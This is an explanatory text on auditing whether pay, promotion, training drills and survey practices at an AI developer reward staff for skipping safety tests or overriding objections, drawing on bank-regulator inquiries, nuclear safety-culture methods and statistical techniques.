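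A heavily weighted measure doesn't create differences in bonuses if everyone gets the same score on it. Suppose safety counts for 50% of a bonus and launches for 30%, but every lead scores between 90 and 92 on safety and between 40 and 100 on launches. Two leads' weighted scores can then differ by at most 1 point because of safety and 18 because of launches. So the auditor should calculate the weights from actual scores as well as copying them from the plan. APRA found that 7 of the 12 institutions tied bonuses more closely to company-wide financial results than to individual performance, and that executives at the same institution rarely received very different bonuses.

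The performance period matters because a safety failure may come long after the bonus is paid. In *How are Bankers Paid?*, Bennett, Gopalan and Thakor (2020) found more tail risk, roughly the risk of rare and extreme losses, at banks where pay depended more on short-term measures. Riskier banks may prefer to pay that way, so the finding doesn't prove that short periods cause risk.

The auditor should look up the row in the table for whoever does the judging. Ines's vice-president decides how her review treats a delay, and he would lose his bonus over the same delay. At half of APRA's institutions, even the chief risk officer had the same financial measures as the other executives.

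### The reasons panels give

A promotion panel can ignore its own criteria, so the auditor also has to code the reasons given in actual promotion cases, successful and unsuccessful. It helps if someone else first removes the outcome from each file, so that the coder doesn't know who was promoted.

Suppose the written criteria give equal weight to delivery, technical skill, safety judgement and helping colleagues. Of 20 successful cases, 18 mention a launch and only three mention a safety decision. But 17 of 20 unsuccessful cases also mention a launch, so launches can't have made much difference to the outcomes. Delayed launches are more informative, since they come up in one successful case and seven unsuccessful ones. The auditor still has to read why each launch slipped, because a panel may fairly mark down a lead who planned badly.

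Panel members usually write their reasons after they have decided, and launches are easier to describe than judgement, so earlier drafts are better evidence than the panel's written reasons. If Ines's manager first praised her for waiting for a test and then deleted the sentence, he may have only needed the space, or he may have thought it would hurt her chances.

### What the drills teach

For each drill, the auditor records the right answer (stop the release, continue, or ask someone senior) and how trainers treated people who gave it. The auditor can also quickly check what someone would score by always giving the same answer. If 17 of 20 practice alarms are false, a person who clears every alarm scores 85% and passes a test with an 80% pass mark without recognising any real faults. The company may have a good reason for this mix, since most alarms in daily work are false too, but it could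 keep the mix and score false and real alarms separately. The same person would then score 0 out of 3 on the real ones. Making every alarm real wouldn't help, because people could pass by always stopping the release.

Trainers' comments after a drill can also discourage trainees from stopping a launch. If a trainee correctly halts an imaginary launch and then hears a trainer joke about the customers she has upset, she learns that stopping is unwelcome, and the score sheet doesn't record that.

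Written tests can be just as uninformative. Suppose a quiz has four choices per question, shows which answers were wrong, and allows unlimited retakes with the same questions. Anyone who avoids repeating a wrong answer will have full marks by the fourth attempt. The auditor can ask for the number of attempts, or give the quiz to new employees who haven't taken the course. If most of them pass, a 98% pass rate is no evidence that the course works. The near-perfect scores at Malmstrom are a reason to be wary of such a figure. A better test of competence is whether people who passed notice a real fault in an unannounced drill.

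### Four patterns in release records

Ines's company launches one model a quarter, which is too few for most statistics. Suppose a much larger developer has 120 releases in three years, counting updates and models for internal use.

The number of waivers would rise with the number of releases, so the auditor needs the share of releases that had a waiver. Suppose 12 of the 40 releases in the last two weeks of a quarter had one (30%), compared with 8 of the 80 earlier releases (10%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the largest products may launch at the end of a quarter and face more requirements, some of which don't fit them. To check this, the auditor can compare waivers per requirement within the same product. The waiver rate can also rise because staff who used to skip tests quietly have started asking permission, which is an improvement. In that case, the number of unfinished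 tests without a waiver should fall as waivers rise.

The auditor divides the number of days testers had by the number in the first version of the plan, because someone may have shortened later versions to fit the launch date. A low ratio may mean that better tools have made testing faster, but then tests should be short whether or not the model reached the testers on time. Suppose tests planned for ten days take nine when the model arrives on time, but only five when it arrives five days late. Four of the five days of delay then came out of testing time, which better tools can't explain.

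Auditors should read objections as well as count them. For each closed objection, the auditor notes whether staff recorded a new test result, a change to the model, an explanation, or nothing before closing it. An objection closed without new evidence may have rested on a misunderstanding that a colleague cleared up. If so, the person who raised it should be able to confirm that, and ideally the record already contains their agreement.

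New paperwork doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. At Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, internal auditors found a fault in online sales of an insurance product to customers who could not have claimed all its benefits. The bank made some changes and told the board's audit committee in February 2016 that the issue was closed. Eighteen months later, a regulator announced that the bank would refund 65,000 customers more than A$10 million. APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) concluded that the bank had failed to deal with the root cause. An AI developer's auditor should therefore sample closed objections and have the original tests rerun.

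Risk ratings can also cluster just below the level that blocks a release. Suppose a model is blocked if it scores 70 or more, and the records contain 18 models with scores from 65 to 69 but only four from 70 to 74. If models in this range were equally likely to fall on either side of the line, at least 18 of the 22 would fall below it about once in 460 times. The clustering could well be innocent, though, because engineers may have improved the safeguards on models that first scored 72 until they scored 68, which is the kind of improvement the blocking score is meant to prompt.

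To tell whether the release gate worked or the rating was adjusted to fit the launch, the auditor can ask for every model's first score and a list of what changed afterwards. If the safeguards changed, the gate probably worked, but if only the wording of the assessment changed, someone may have adjusted the rating. Staff may also have repeated the test and kept the best result. If a model that should fail has a one in four chance of passing a noisy test, running the test four times gives it a 68% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.75⁴).

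### Bad ratings that cost nothing

The Commonwealth Bank inquiry also carried out the simplest test of pay, comparing each person's risk rating with their bonus. From 2015, the bank gave every employee eligible for a bonus one of three ratings for how they handled risk. Employees who had "not met" the requirements lost their whole bonus, and managers could decide whether to cut the bonuses of those who had "partially met" them.

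In the 2015/16 financial year, 738 employees had "partially met" the requirements, and 457 of them (62%) lost none of their bonus. Of the 281 who lost some, 207 lost 10% or less. No general managers or more senior staff with this rating lost anything, although internal auditors and APRA were warning the bank about weak controls at the time. APRA's panel accepted that some people had mitigating circumstances or faced other discipline, but thought the numbers were too large for the rule to be credible.

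Anyone with both columns of data could have made this cross-tabulation in an afternoon. Yet the panel found no evidence that the board had ever received or asked for such figures. The bank couldn't supply some of the data the panel wanted, and could supply other data only for the latest year.

In early August 2017, the board's pay committee was planning to cut top executives' annual bonuses by 10% for long-standing risk problems, with further cuts of 10% to 25% for specific failures. Then AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, announced legal action against the bank over its money-laundering controls, and the board cut those bonuses to zero. According to the panel, the committee had already known enough about the weak controls to make a larger cut. An auditor should therefore compare the date of each penalty with the dates when the company and the public learned of the problem. If penalties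 come only after the public finds out, staff have a reason to hide problems.

The panel also found a counterexample. After a risk failure at the bank's New Zealand subsidiary, the responsible general manager lost their whole bonus. The subsidiary's chief executive and people who could have spotted the problem earlier also lost money. The auditor of an AI developer should look as hard for cases like this, which count against the claim being tested, as for cases that support it.

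### Sixty release leads

Promotions are harder to test than bonuses, since people compete for a limited number of posts and no rule sets how much an override should count against a candidate. Suppose that at the larger developer, 24 release leads overrode a safety objection in the past three years, and 36 delayed a launch because of one. Of those who overrode, 12 (50%) won promotion, compared with 9 (25%) of those who delayed.

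The gap is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/24 + 0.25 × 0.75/36) = 0.125

or 12.5 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 0 to 50 points. The data are consistent with almost no difference and with an enormous one, although a middling gap fits them best.

The company replies that leads on its flagship models do the most demanding work and so win more promotions. The auditor checks this by splitting the figures by product.

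| | Overrode an objection | Delayed the launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 0 points |
| Other products | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 11 points |
| All leads | 12 of 24 (50%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 25 points |

The gap disappears on flagship models and is 11 points elsewhere. If the auditor averages the two gaps, weighting each by the number of leads in its row (24 and 36), the result is about 6 points. Most of the original gap arose because two-thirds of the leads who overrode an objection worked on flagship models, compared with 22% of those who delayed. This is called confounding. Product type affects promotion and is also associated with overriding, so it can make overriding look more rewarding than it is.

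The split doesn't clear the company, however, because dividing a small sample made the estimate less precise. The 95% interval for the 6-point average runs from about −19 to 32 points, which still includes the original 25.

### When the flagship is the reward

A more serious problem is that splitting the leads by product can hide part of the reward for overriding an objection. Suppose all 60 leads worked on ordinary products when they made their decisions. Executives later gave flagship jobs to 16 of the 24 who had overridden an objection, but to only 8 of the 36 who had delayed. The table would look the same, even though the flagship jobs were part of the reward.

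The size of the hidden part is easy to estimate. If executives had moved leads who overrode an objection to flagships at the same 22% rate as the others, and each group's promotion rate within a product had stayed the same, then

0.22 × 62.5% + 0.78 × 25% ≈ 33%

of them would have won promotion, instead of 50%. So about 17 of the 25 points would come from the assignments. An auditor who reported only the 6-point gap would have removed most of the effect that the audit was meant to find.

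The auditor needs the date each lead joined their product. The split is reasonable if leads joined before deciding on the objection, but the full gap is closer to the truth if they joined afterwards. Some leads may have earned their flagship job with an earlier override, so the auditor should use the product each lead was working on at the first decision in the records. Where the dates are missing, it's better to report both figures and say what each assumes.

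The same caution applies to performance ratings. *Gender, Performance, and Promotion in the Labor Market for Commercial Bankers* (Ceccarelli, Herpfer and Ongena, 2023) compared promotion rates for men and women at the same institution in the same year, and checked whether differences in performance explained the gap. Comparing people within one company and year makes sense for overrides too. But if managers gave a lead a high rating because she launched on time, comparing only leads with equal ratings would again hide the reward.

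Promoting a lead after an override is sometimes right, because some objections are mistaken and a lead who recognises this and says so openly has shown good judgement. A reviewer who doesn't know which leads were promoted should read all 24 overrides and decide whether the evidence available at the time justified each launch. If leads with a weak case for launching were promoted as often as leads with a strong one, the company was probably not promoting them for their judgement.

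### Following bankers' careers

*Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) tested whether bankers' careers suffer when their loans go bad. The economists collected bankers' signatures from loan agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, then looked up the careers of 1,436 signers on an online networking site. When a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit downgraded, the banker who signed the loan became nearly 50% more likely to leave the bank.

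Reckless people might both make bad loans and change jobs often, so the researchers also compared these bankers with others who had recently taken part in at least one of the same shared loans but had no such failure. The difference remained, though it was smaller for directors and for bankers with more than ten years' experience. In the published version, Gao, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) reported that the difference was larger when the loan had loose terms, which suggests that banks were punishing poor decisions and not only bad luck.

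The 2017 version also found that bankers who lent unusually large amounts were more likely to be promoted. So the banks penalised bad loans but also rewarded the volume that can lead to them. An auditor who tested only the penalties or only the rewards would have misunderstood the incentives. Signatures on release approvals would allow a similar study at an AI developer, because they link a named person to a decision whose results may appear years later.

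By contrast, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, found that senior bankers who had worked on mortgage securities kept their jobs, won promotion and found outside jobs about as often as similar colleagues in the same banks. This was true even of those who had signed deals with heavy losses and high rates of misreporting. One possible reason for the difference is that a bank bears part of the loss on a corporate loan but sells mortgage securities to other investors. If so, AI developers should worry, because much of the harm from a bad release would also fall on outsiders.

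The job market can distort all these comparisons. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers’ Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured hiring at other institutions where a bank's staff had former colleagues. Bankers were normally more likely to leave when their borrowers got into financial trouble, but a one-standard-deviation improvement in outside opportunities offset 80% to 86% of that increase. Bankers with better opportunities also lent to riskier borrowers. The researchers have to assume that hiring elsewhere wasn't connected with lending in some other way, though they tested several alternatives.

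When AI developers are competing hard for staff, a company may dismiss few people in a year because its managers think they can't replace them, rather than because it has become tolerant of shortcuts. The threat of losing a job also means less to a release lead who has an offer from a rival. An auditor should compare release leads within the same year, and find out where those who left went and whether they left before or after the problem came to light.

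### Few cases, lost files and decisions nobody wrote down

With 60 leads, a single case can change the conclusion. If one of the 12 promoted leads who overrode an objection had not been promoted, the interval would run from about −4 to 45 points, and a careless auditor would report "no significant difference". Even if the true gap were 25 points, a comparison of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would need about 58 leads in each group.

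Small samples also produce false alarms, especially when an auditor tests many things. If nothing is wrong and the auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. This is another reason to test only the claims agreed beforehand. At a company the size of Ines's, the auditor should mostly read the few cases closely rather than rely on percentages.

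Missing files can distort results more than chance does, because they are rarely missing at random. Gao and colleagues' sample fell from 22,876 loan agreements to 2,486 when they required an online career history for the banker. Bankers who maintain a public profile may well have had better careers than those who don't. An auditor with the company's own personnel files avoids this problem, but those files may not include people who have left.

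Suppose six more leads delayed a launch and then resigned, and the company has deleted their promotion files. If none of them had been promoted, the rate for leads who delayed would be 9 of 42, or 21%, and the gap would grow to 29 points. If all six had been, the rate would be 15 of 42, or 36%, and the gap would shrink to 14 points. The auditor can report this range without guessing how many were promoted. Here a gap remains even under the assumption most favourable to the company. With 20 missing files, that assumption would eliminate the gap, because the rate for leads who delayed would be 29 of 56, or 52%.

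Decisions made in conversation are the hardest for an auditor to deal with because they leave no record to count. If a lead talks a tester out of filing an objection, the launch appears in the records as unopposed. The 24 recorded overrides then come only from leads who were open enough to leave the objection on file, and the comparison leaves out leads who did something worse by keeping objections from being filed.

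Pay decisions can also go undocumented. In almost half of the 12 institutions that APRA reviewed, the board committee approved senior executives' pay largely on the basis of a discussion and general assurances from the chief executive or chief risk officer. In 2016, managers at Commonwealth Bank struggled to establish who was responsible for a failure to send required reports to AUSTRAC, because so much time had passed, few documents existed and the executives in charge had left. Money Management reported that APRA later planned a stronger standard that would require banks to be open with the regulator about how they decide pay.

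An auditor shouldn't assume that an undocumented decision was a bad one, but can often find traces of it in calendar entries, chat messages and the editing history of a test plan. If the biologists at Ines's company drafted an objection on Tuesday, met the vice-president on Wednesday and never filed the objection, the auditor at least knows whom to ask about the meeting.

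## Asking staff through interviews, surveys and scenarios

Suppose Ines's lead biologist drafted an objection on Tuesday, met the vice-president on Wednesday and then filed nothing. The calendar shows they met, but not what he told her. He may have answered her concern, or he may have mentioned that her team's budget was coming up for review. Managers rarely write down such remarks or the praise they give in a corridor, and a team that has quietly agreed to skip a test will keep that out of the records too.

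The auditor interviews some staff first to learn which questions are worth asking everyone else. A survey then estimates how common a problem is. The auditor also gives managers invented scenarios to test how they judge caution when they don't know that anyone is comparing their answers.

### The last release that somebody delayed

If the auditor asks an employee whether her company values caution, she will probably say yes, because that is the official answer and she may believe it. It's better to ask about an event: "Tell me about the last release that somebody delayed. What happened to that person?" She then has to name someone, and the auditor can look that person up. The auditor can also ask what the vice-president said at the next meeting, which project the person got afterwards, and how the employee knows.

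Suppose five employees say that a lead called Tomas lost a promotion for holding up a launch. If all five heard it from Tomas, the auditor has only one source for the claim. But believing it gives all five a reason not to delay a launch themselves, even if the promotion panel turned Tomas down for something else. The auditor should therefore record the belief and the event separately, and check the event against the panel's file. If nobody remembers a delayed release but the records list six, people at the company evidently don't talk about delays, and the auditor should ask why.

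The auditor, not the company, should choose whom to interview. Suppose one employee in ten has seen a manager punish someone for a delay. An auditor who interviews 20 randomly chosen employees has an 88% chance of including at least one witness (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only half of the witnesses would admit what they saw, the chance of hearing about a punishment falls to 64%. The sample should also cover every rank, since NASA's managers and workers gave opposite accounts of schedule pressure before the Columbia accident.

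The audit should also include former staff, because people the company punished for caution are more likely than others to have left. Some will have a grievance, and some will still own shares and want the company to do well, so the auditor should ask them for names and dates to check against the records.

### How the Dutch central bank examines a boardroom

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), began to supervise how people in financial firms behave as well as how much capital the firms hold. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) describes the method, which the bank had used in more than 50 assessments by then.

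1. Inspectors read the firm's documents and choose one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, to examine closely.
2. They meet the board and explain what they are looking for.
3. Board members assess themselves in writing, and inspectors interview them and some of their staff about the decision. The inspectors may also survey employees and send two observers to a board meeting.
4. Each inspector sorts the findings alone before the team compares them. The team accepts a pattern only if several methods show it.
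5. Colleagues who took no part in the inspection, some of them from another regulator, challenge the conclusions.

Focusing on one decision helps because people find it harder to give general answers about a particular week. At an AI developer, the decision could be a launch like the one planned for Thursday. The inspectors ask what each person's formal role was and then what that person actually did.

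DNB puts interviews at the centre of its method partly because nobody can help the interviewee with an answer. But a company can still coach people beforehand, and repeated phrases may be a sign of this. Inspectors noticed that members of one board kept using the word "respect" and asked each of them what it meant. The members were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise one another plainly. DNB classed this as a risk, although the cause wasn't coaching. If five release leads all say that the company "ships responsibly", the auditor can ask each of them when that last delayed a launch.

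More than half of the boards that DNB assessed in those first years had serious cultural problems. DNB concentrates on firms where it sees a risk, so this share may not hold for all boards. *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), DNB's review of its later work at 19 banks, says that existing concerns had prompted most of the examinations.

*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is an independent account of the programme, based on interviews with 25 DNB staff, executives and advisers. Some bankers said that a board soon forgets the observers. But one said his board settled its disagreements before the observed meeting, in case the inspectors mistook them for dysfunction, and an adviser said that clients postponed sensitive topics. An auditor who observes launch meetings should therefore attend more than one and ask junior staff afterwards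 whether they were typical.

Several interviewees also criticised DNB for concentrating on the top of each firm. One banker thought middle managers did most to change a bank's culture. At Ines's company, middle managers write most of the performance reviews.

Many bankers believed that anything they said could affect DNB's separate test of whether they were fit to hold their jobs, though DNB's staff denied any direct link. A lawyer who advised boards thought the programme had changed behaviour only because of this fear, but the fear also gives people a reason to hide problems. An auditor who depends on candour should promise that interview notes will not reach anyone who decides on pay or dismissal, and should have the power to keep that promise. Conley and colleagues concluded that the response to the programme was generally positive but that its tangible effect remained unproven.

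### How nuclear plants assess themselves

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a similar mix of methods for nuclear sites. The main difference is that a plant assesses itself, usually with a team of 8 to 12 people from different ranks and departments, including at least one specialist in safety culture. Insiders understand the work, but at an AI developer they would also own shares and hope for promotion. They should therefore help an outside auditor rather than lead the audit of rewards themselves.

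The agency prefers interviews with very few prepared questions, which might begin, "Tell me about a normal working day." The interviewer can then see whether staff raise safety unprompted. Such interviews are hard to do well and hard to compare, so an auditor could begin this way and then ask about the last delayed release.

The agency also tells assessors to finish describing a culture before they judge it against a standard. This is good advice for auditors who arrive with claims to test, because they can easily mistake an ambiguous answer for support.

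Group discussions can bring up things people wouldn't think of alone, but differences in rank distort what people say. In the agency's illustrative case, a senior manager opens a discussion by talking for several minutes, then interrupts people and tells one of them they are wrong. Everyone else watches the manager before speaking. An auditor would learn how much the manager's approval matters, but not what the others think, so Ines and her vice-president belong in separate groups.

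### What a safety-climate survey can predict

Researchers use "safety climate" to mean employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. A survey measures it by asking how much people agree with statements such as "My manager would support me if I delayed a release to finish a test." The answers show what staff believe, and beliefs about rewards influence how staff behave even when those beliefs are wrong.

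*Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), found that safe behavior was most closely related to people's safety knowledge and motivation, with safety climate close behind. Accidents and injuries were most closely related to a work group's shared safety climate. An auditor should therefore look at results team by team, because a company-wide average could hide one bad team.

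Surveys predict accidents less well. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites several meta-analyses as showing that climate is a "robust" predictor of safety outcomes, but a consistent link can still be small. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found only weak links between safe behaviour and accidents. Suppose, for example, that the correlation between a team's climate score and its injuries is −0.2, and the auditor splits teams in half on both measures. About 56% of the low-scoring teams would then be in the higher-injury half, compared with 44% of the high-scoring teams. The auditor could use that difference to decide which teams to interview first, but it would not justify accusing a team's manager.

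The timing of a survey also affects how to read its scores. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, point out that many studies compared survey answers with injuries that had already happened. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt may rate safety low because of the accident, in which case the survey hasn't predicted it. In Clarke's analysis, the link between survey scores and accidents held up across settings only in studies that counted accidents occurring after the survey. Low scores at an AI developer a month after a security failure would likewise be partly a reaction to it.

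All this research concerns injuries at work. Staff at an AI developer could rate their own safety highly while releasing a model that endangers other people, so the auditor has to write questions about releases. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* argues that researchers should treat a part of safety climate as key only if it predicts actual safety performance, and nobody yet knows how well AI staff's answers about releases predict failures.

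### Silence, small teams and high scores

The IAEA advises surveying everyone if possible, or otherwise a random sample of at least 20%, and treating results with caution if fewer than 70% respond. Suppose 60% of staff answer, and 80% of those say they feel able to object to a launch. The true share of all staff who feel able to object could then be anywhere from 48%, if none of the non-respondents do, to 88%, if all of them do. People who are afraid to object may also be afraid to answer the survey, so the lower figure deserves attention.

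Staff often have good reason to fear being identified. In the IAEA's illustrative case, one manager strongly disagrees with a statement, and the person analysing the answers thinks he can guess who it is. A minimum group size helps but doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the company publishes an average score of 5.00 for a team of 12, and 5.36 for the 11 members who aren't its lead. The totals are 60 and 59, so readers can work out that the lead answered 1. The auditor should keep the raw answers away from the company and check whether comparing published figures would reveal one person's answer.

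High scores can mislead as well. The EU Code lists, as one sign of a healthy culture, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, so developers have a reason to want good results. If a manager's bonus also depends on the score, the manager can raise it by treating objectors better or by reminding the team that the survey affects everyone's budget. If the score jumps but staff file no more objections than before, there is reason to suspect that the manager pressured the team. It's safer to leave survey scores out of pay decisions and have an outsider run the survey.

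### Letting a die protect the answer

People may not admit to skipping a required check, even in an anonymous survey. The auditor can protect them better by adding chance to their answers. According to *Randomized Response*, a guide from Utrecht University, Warner devised the first such method in 1965. He gave each person two statements and used a die, card or coin to choose which one the person answered.

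A simpler version uses one question, such as "In the past year, have you skipped a required safety check?" Everyone rolls a die privately. People who roll a 1 answer yes, people who roll a 6 answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes might mean only that the person rolled a 1.

Suppose 300 employees take part and 84 of them (28%) say yes. The die should have told about 50 people to say yes and 50 to say no, leaving 200 truthful answers. Of the 84 who said yes, about 34 were therefore answering truthfully, and 34 out of 200 is 17%. As a formula, the estimated share is

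(0.28 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.17

Its standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72/300) / 0.667, or 3.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 25%.

Protecting respondents with the die makes the estimate less precise. If 300 people answered a direct question honestly and 17% said yes, the interval would run from about 13% to 21%. To get an interval that narrow with the die, the auditor would need about 960 people. But people may not answer the direct question honestly. If half of those who skipped a check denied it, the auditor would get an estimate of 8.5%, with an interval of about 5% to 12% that excludes the true figure of 17%.

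Evidence from politics suggests that such lying can be substantial. Zhou (2019) describes surveys that asked about sensitive subjects indirectly, including through randomised answers. In Nicaragua, 2.4% of people admitted to vote buying when asked directly, while indirect methods produced an estimate of 24.3%. A higher figure isn't automatically more accurate, but Zhou also describes a case where a survey could be checked against the actual result. A direct survey question about a 2011 referendum in Mississippi underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 percentage points.

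The die doesn't protect people completely. In the example, a manager who saw that someone had answered yes could raise the estimated chance that this person had skipped a check from 17% to 51%, so the auditor should still collect the answers without names. The die should be a physical one, because staff may reasonably suspect that a program on a company laptop records the roll.

Some people won't follow the instructions. An employee who has never skipped a check may refuse to say yes just because they rolled a 1. If 10 of the 50 people told to say yes said no instead, the count would fall from 84 to 74 and the estimate from 17% to 12%. Careless answers can raise the estimate, because someone who answers at random says yes half the time. If 30 of the 300 people did this, the estimate would rise to about 20%.

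To test for both problems, the auditor can add a question about skipping a check that the company has never had. About 50 of the 300 people should say yes. If only 30 do, many people are ignoring the die, and the main estimate is probably too low.

The method also needs a large group. With 30 people and the same 28% saying yes, the interval would run from zero to 41%. Even if the auditor split the 300 into equal groups with and without a launch bonus, the two groups' estimates would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method after half a century, but published *rr*, free software that helps researchers work out how many people they need.

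The 17% would also show only how common the shortcut is, not what encouraged it. The survey could use the die again for a second question, about whether people have kept a safety concern to themselves because they feared for their career.

### The same employee with different luck

The survey covers what people did or feared. To find out what managers reward, the auditor can ask them to rate an invented employee, a release lead called Sam, for promotion. Every manager receives the same file except for two details. The first is whether Sam launches with 24 of 40 test scenarios finished or delays for two weeks to finish the rest. The second is whether a user later gets dangerous help from the model. Each of the four versions goes to a quarter of the managers. In the version where Sam delays and a user still gets dangerous help, the user gets it in a way that none of the 40 scenarios covered.

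The auditor randomly assigns each manager a file, as in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiment, so that any difference in ratings beyond chance is due to what the managers read. Suppose the average ratings out of 7 are as follows.

| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sam launched | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Sam delayed | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The top row shows a reward for luck. Sam made the same decision with the same knowledge in both files, but gets 2.5 points more if nobody found the weakness. Managers could defend part of this gap, because harm is some evidence that a decision was careless. The auditor can weaken that defence by including in every file independent experts' pre-launch estimate of the chance of failure.

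In the left-hand column, Sam gets 0.7 points more for launching than for delaying when nothing goes wrong. If failures follow 1% of such launches, a lead who launches can expect a rating of about 5.58, compared with 4.89 for one who delays. The harsh rating after a failure applies so rarely that it barely reduces this advantage, though because of it a company like this could sincerely believe that it punishes recklessness.

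If ratings typically vary by 1.2 points between managers, 15 managers per version are enough to detect the 2.5-point gap, but the auditor would need about 46 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.7-point gap. Each manager could instead rate four invented employees, one in each situation, but would then be more likely to guess the purpose of the exercise and give the approved answer. Mixing in files about unrelated work makes the purpose harder to guess.

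Ines's colleagues can read the same files and predict how managers will rate Sam. If managers give a cautious Sam 4.9 and staff expect 3.5, either staff have misunderstood their managers or managers rate Sam more generously than they rate real employees. The company's promotion records may show which explanation is right.

### When people say one thing and do another

The IAEA warns that questionnaire results often don't match what happens at a nuclear plant. In its example, staff score 6.7 out of 7 for following procedures, while incident investigations keep finding that they didn't follow them. The staff may be hiding this, or they may see themselves as experts who follow the procedures that matter. For the same reason, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors check how well a plant fixes the problems it has found, as well as observing and interviewing its staff.

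When staff's answers conflict with records of what somebody did, the records are usually better evidence. Staff's answers are better evidence of what they expect to happen to them, provided they feel safe enough to answer. DNB's rule that several methods must agree is a sensible guard against false accusations, but an auditor who applied it strictly would discard a report of a threat that only one person heard.

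Suppose the biologist tells the auditor that the vice-president brought up her budget on Wednesday, and he denies it. The auditor may never establish who is right, but can find out what happened to the budgets of other teams that did file objections.

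## Judging the findings and changing the rewards

The auditor may finish without learning what the vice-president told the biologist on Wednesday. The board still has to decide which rewards to change, so it needs to know how sure the auditor is about each one. Managers can easily rebut an overstated case, but the board can't act on a report that the evidence was "mixed".

### Three grades of finding

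An auditor can claim that written policies reward shortcuts, that staff believe shortcuts are rewarded, or that such rewards changed release decisions. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Grade | Evidence it needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | A clause in force during the audit period, and payments that followed it | A draft, or a plan that managers ignored |
| Believed | Similar answers from staff in several teams who didn't hear the story from each other | One rumour that five people repeat |
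| Changed decisions | Similar releases that went differently where the reward was present, or messages from the time that give the reward as a reason | A bonus and a shortcut in the same quarter |

A reward can meet any one of these grades without meeting the others. Boeing's contract with Southwest included a written reward, but no public evidence shows that individual engineers acted on it. Officers at Malmstrom believed that perfect scores decided promotions, whether or not that was true. The American bank's volume bonus reached the highest grade because loan officers on the bonus changed how they lent, while similar officers on salaries did not.

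To combine the evidence, the auditor can ask how likely each piece would be if the claim were false. Almost every company has a policy in favour of caution, including companies that punish it, so the policy hardly counts either way. A message in which a manager tells a lead that a delay "won't look good in March" counts for much more, because it would be rare at a company that treats delays fairly. The auditor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example when one employee reports the same fear in both the survey and an interview.

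How much proof the board needs depends on what it plans to do. It can rewrite the vice-president's bonus because the written terms are bad, and little is lost if the change turns out to be unnecessary. Disciplining him for threatening the biologist's budget would require much stronger evidence and a separate inquiry in which he could answer the accusation.

### When the policy, the survey and the promotions disagree

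Suppose the auditor of the larger developer, which has 60 release leads, asks whether staff suffer for delaying a launch. The sources appear to conflict.

- In its written policy, the company praises caution and promises that nobody will suffer for delaying a release on safety grounds.
- The auditor surveys 300 release staff and 210 answer. Of those, 84 (40%) expect that a delay would damage their careers.
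- Leads who overrode a safety objection won promotion 6 percentage points more often than leads who delayed, after the auditor allows for product. The 95% interval runs from −19 to 32 points.

The policy is evidence of what the company promises, the survey of what staff expect, and the promotion records of what happened to people, so all three could be accurate.

The 84 who reported fear are 28% of all 300 staff, which is already a large minority. If everyone who didn't answer is also afraid, the share is 58%.

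The promotion records are inconclusive, but they are weak evidence against a very large penalty for delaying. They show a gap of 6 points, with a standard error of about 13. If errors follow the usual bell curve, that estimate is about 2.6 times as likely when there is no real gap as when the gap is 25 points. But the records fit a 12-point gap as well as they fit no gap, because 6 is halfway between the two, and a 12-point penalty would be serious.

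The auditor then checks whether fear reduced objections to releases. Staff filed objections to 27 of 60 releases (45%) in the half of the teams that reported the most fear, and to 35 of 60 (58%) in the other half. It is plausible that fear discouraged objections, but this 13-point difference doesn't establish it, because the interval runs from −4 to 31 points and the more fearful teams may have had safer products.

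An auditor could defend the following conclusion.

The company's written policy protects staff who delay a release for safety, but at least 28% of release staff expect a delay to damage their careers. The audit did not establish whether they are right, because the promotion records are equally consistent with a moderate penalty and with no penalty. It also did not establish that this fear changed any release decision. The company should address the fear now, and should not cite this report as evidence that its promotion process does not penalize delays.

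On these grades, staff believe the company penalizes caution, no written rule does so, and any effect on decisions is unproven. "The company punishes caution" would therefore claim too much. "The audit found no evidence that the company punishes caution" would be literally defensible if the survey counts only as evidence of what staff believe, but most readers would think the audit had cleared the company.

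Managers will probably reply that staff have misunderstood the company and that better communication would fix it. They can easily test this by naming, with permission, some leads who delayed a launch and were later promoted. The company in this example has nine. If it had none, or if none of the nine wanted colleagues to know about the delay, communication would not be the main problem.

### Repairing Ines's bonus

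Ines's written terms include a $50,000 bonus, and the earlier calculation put her gain from the shortcut at $49,000. The board could change those terms in several ways.

It could defer half the bonus and cancel that half only if investigators trace an accident to her. At the earlier odds (a 1% chance of an accident and a 20% chance that investigators trace it), her expected cost rises by

0.01 × 0.20 × $25,000 = $50

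A board might be proud of this reform, but it would hardly affect her decision.

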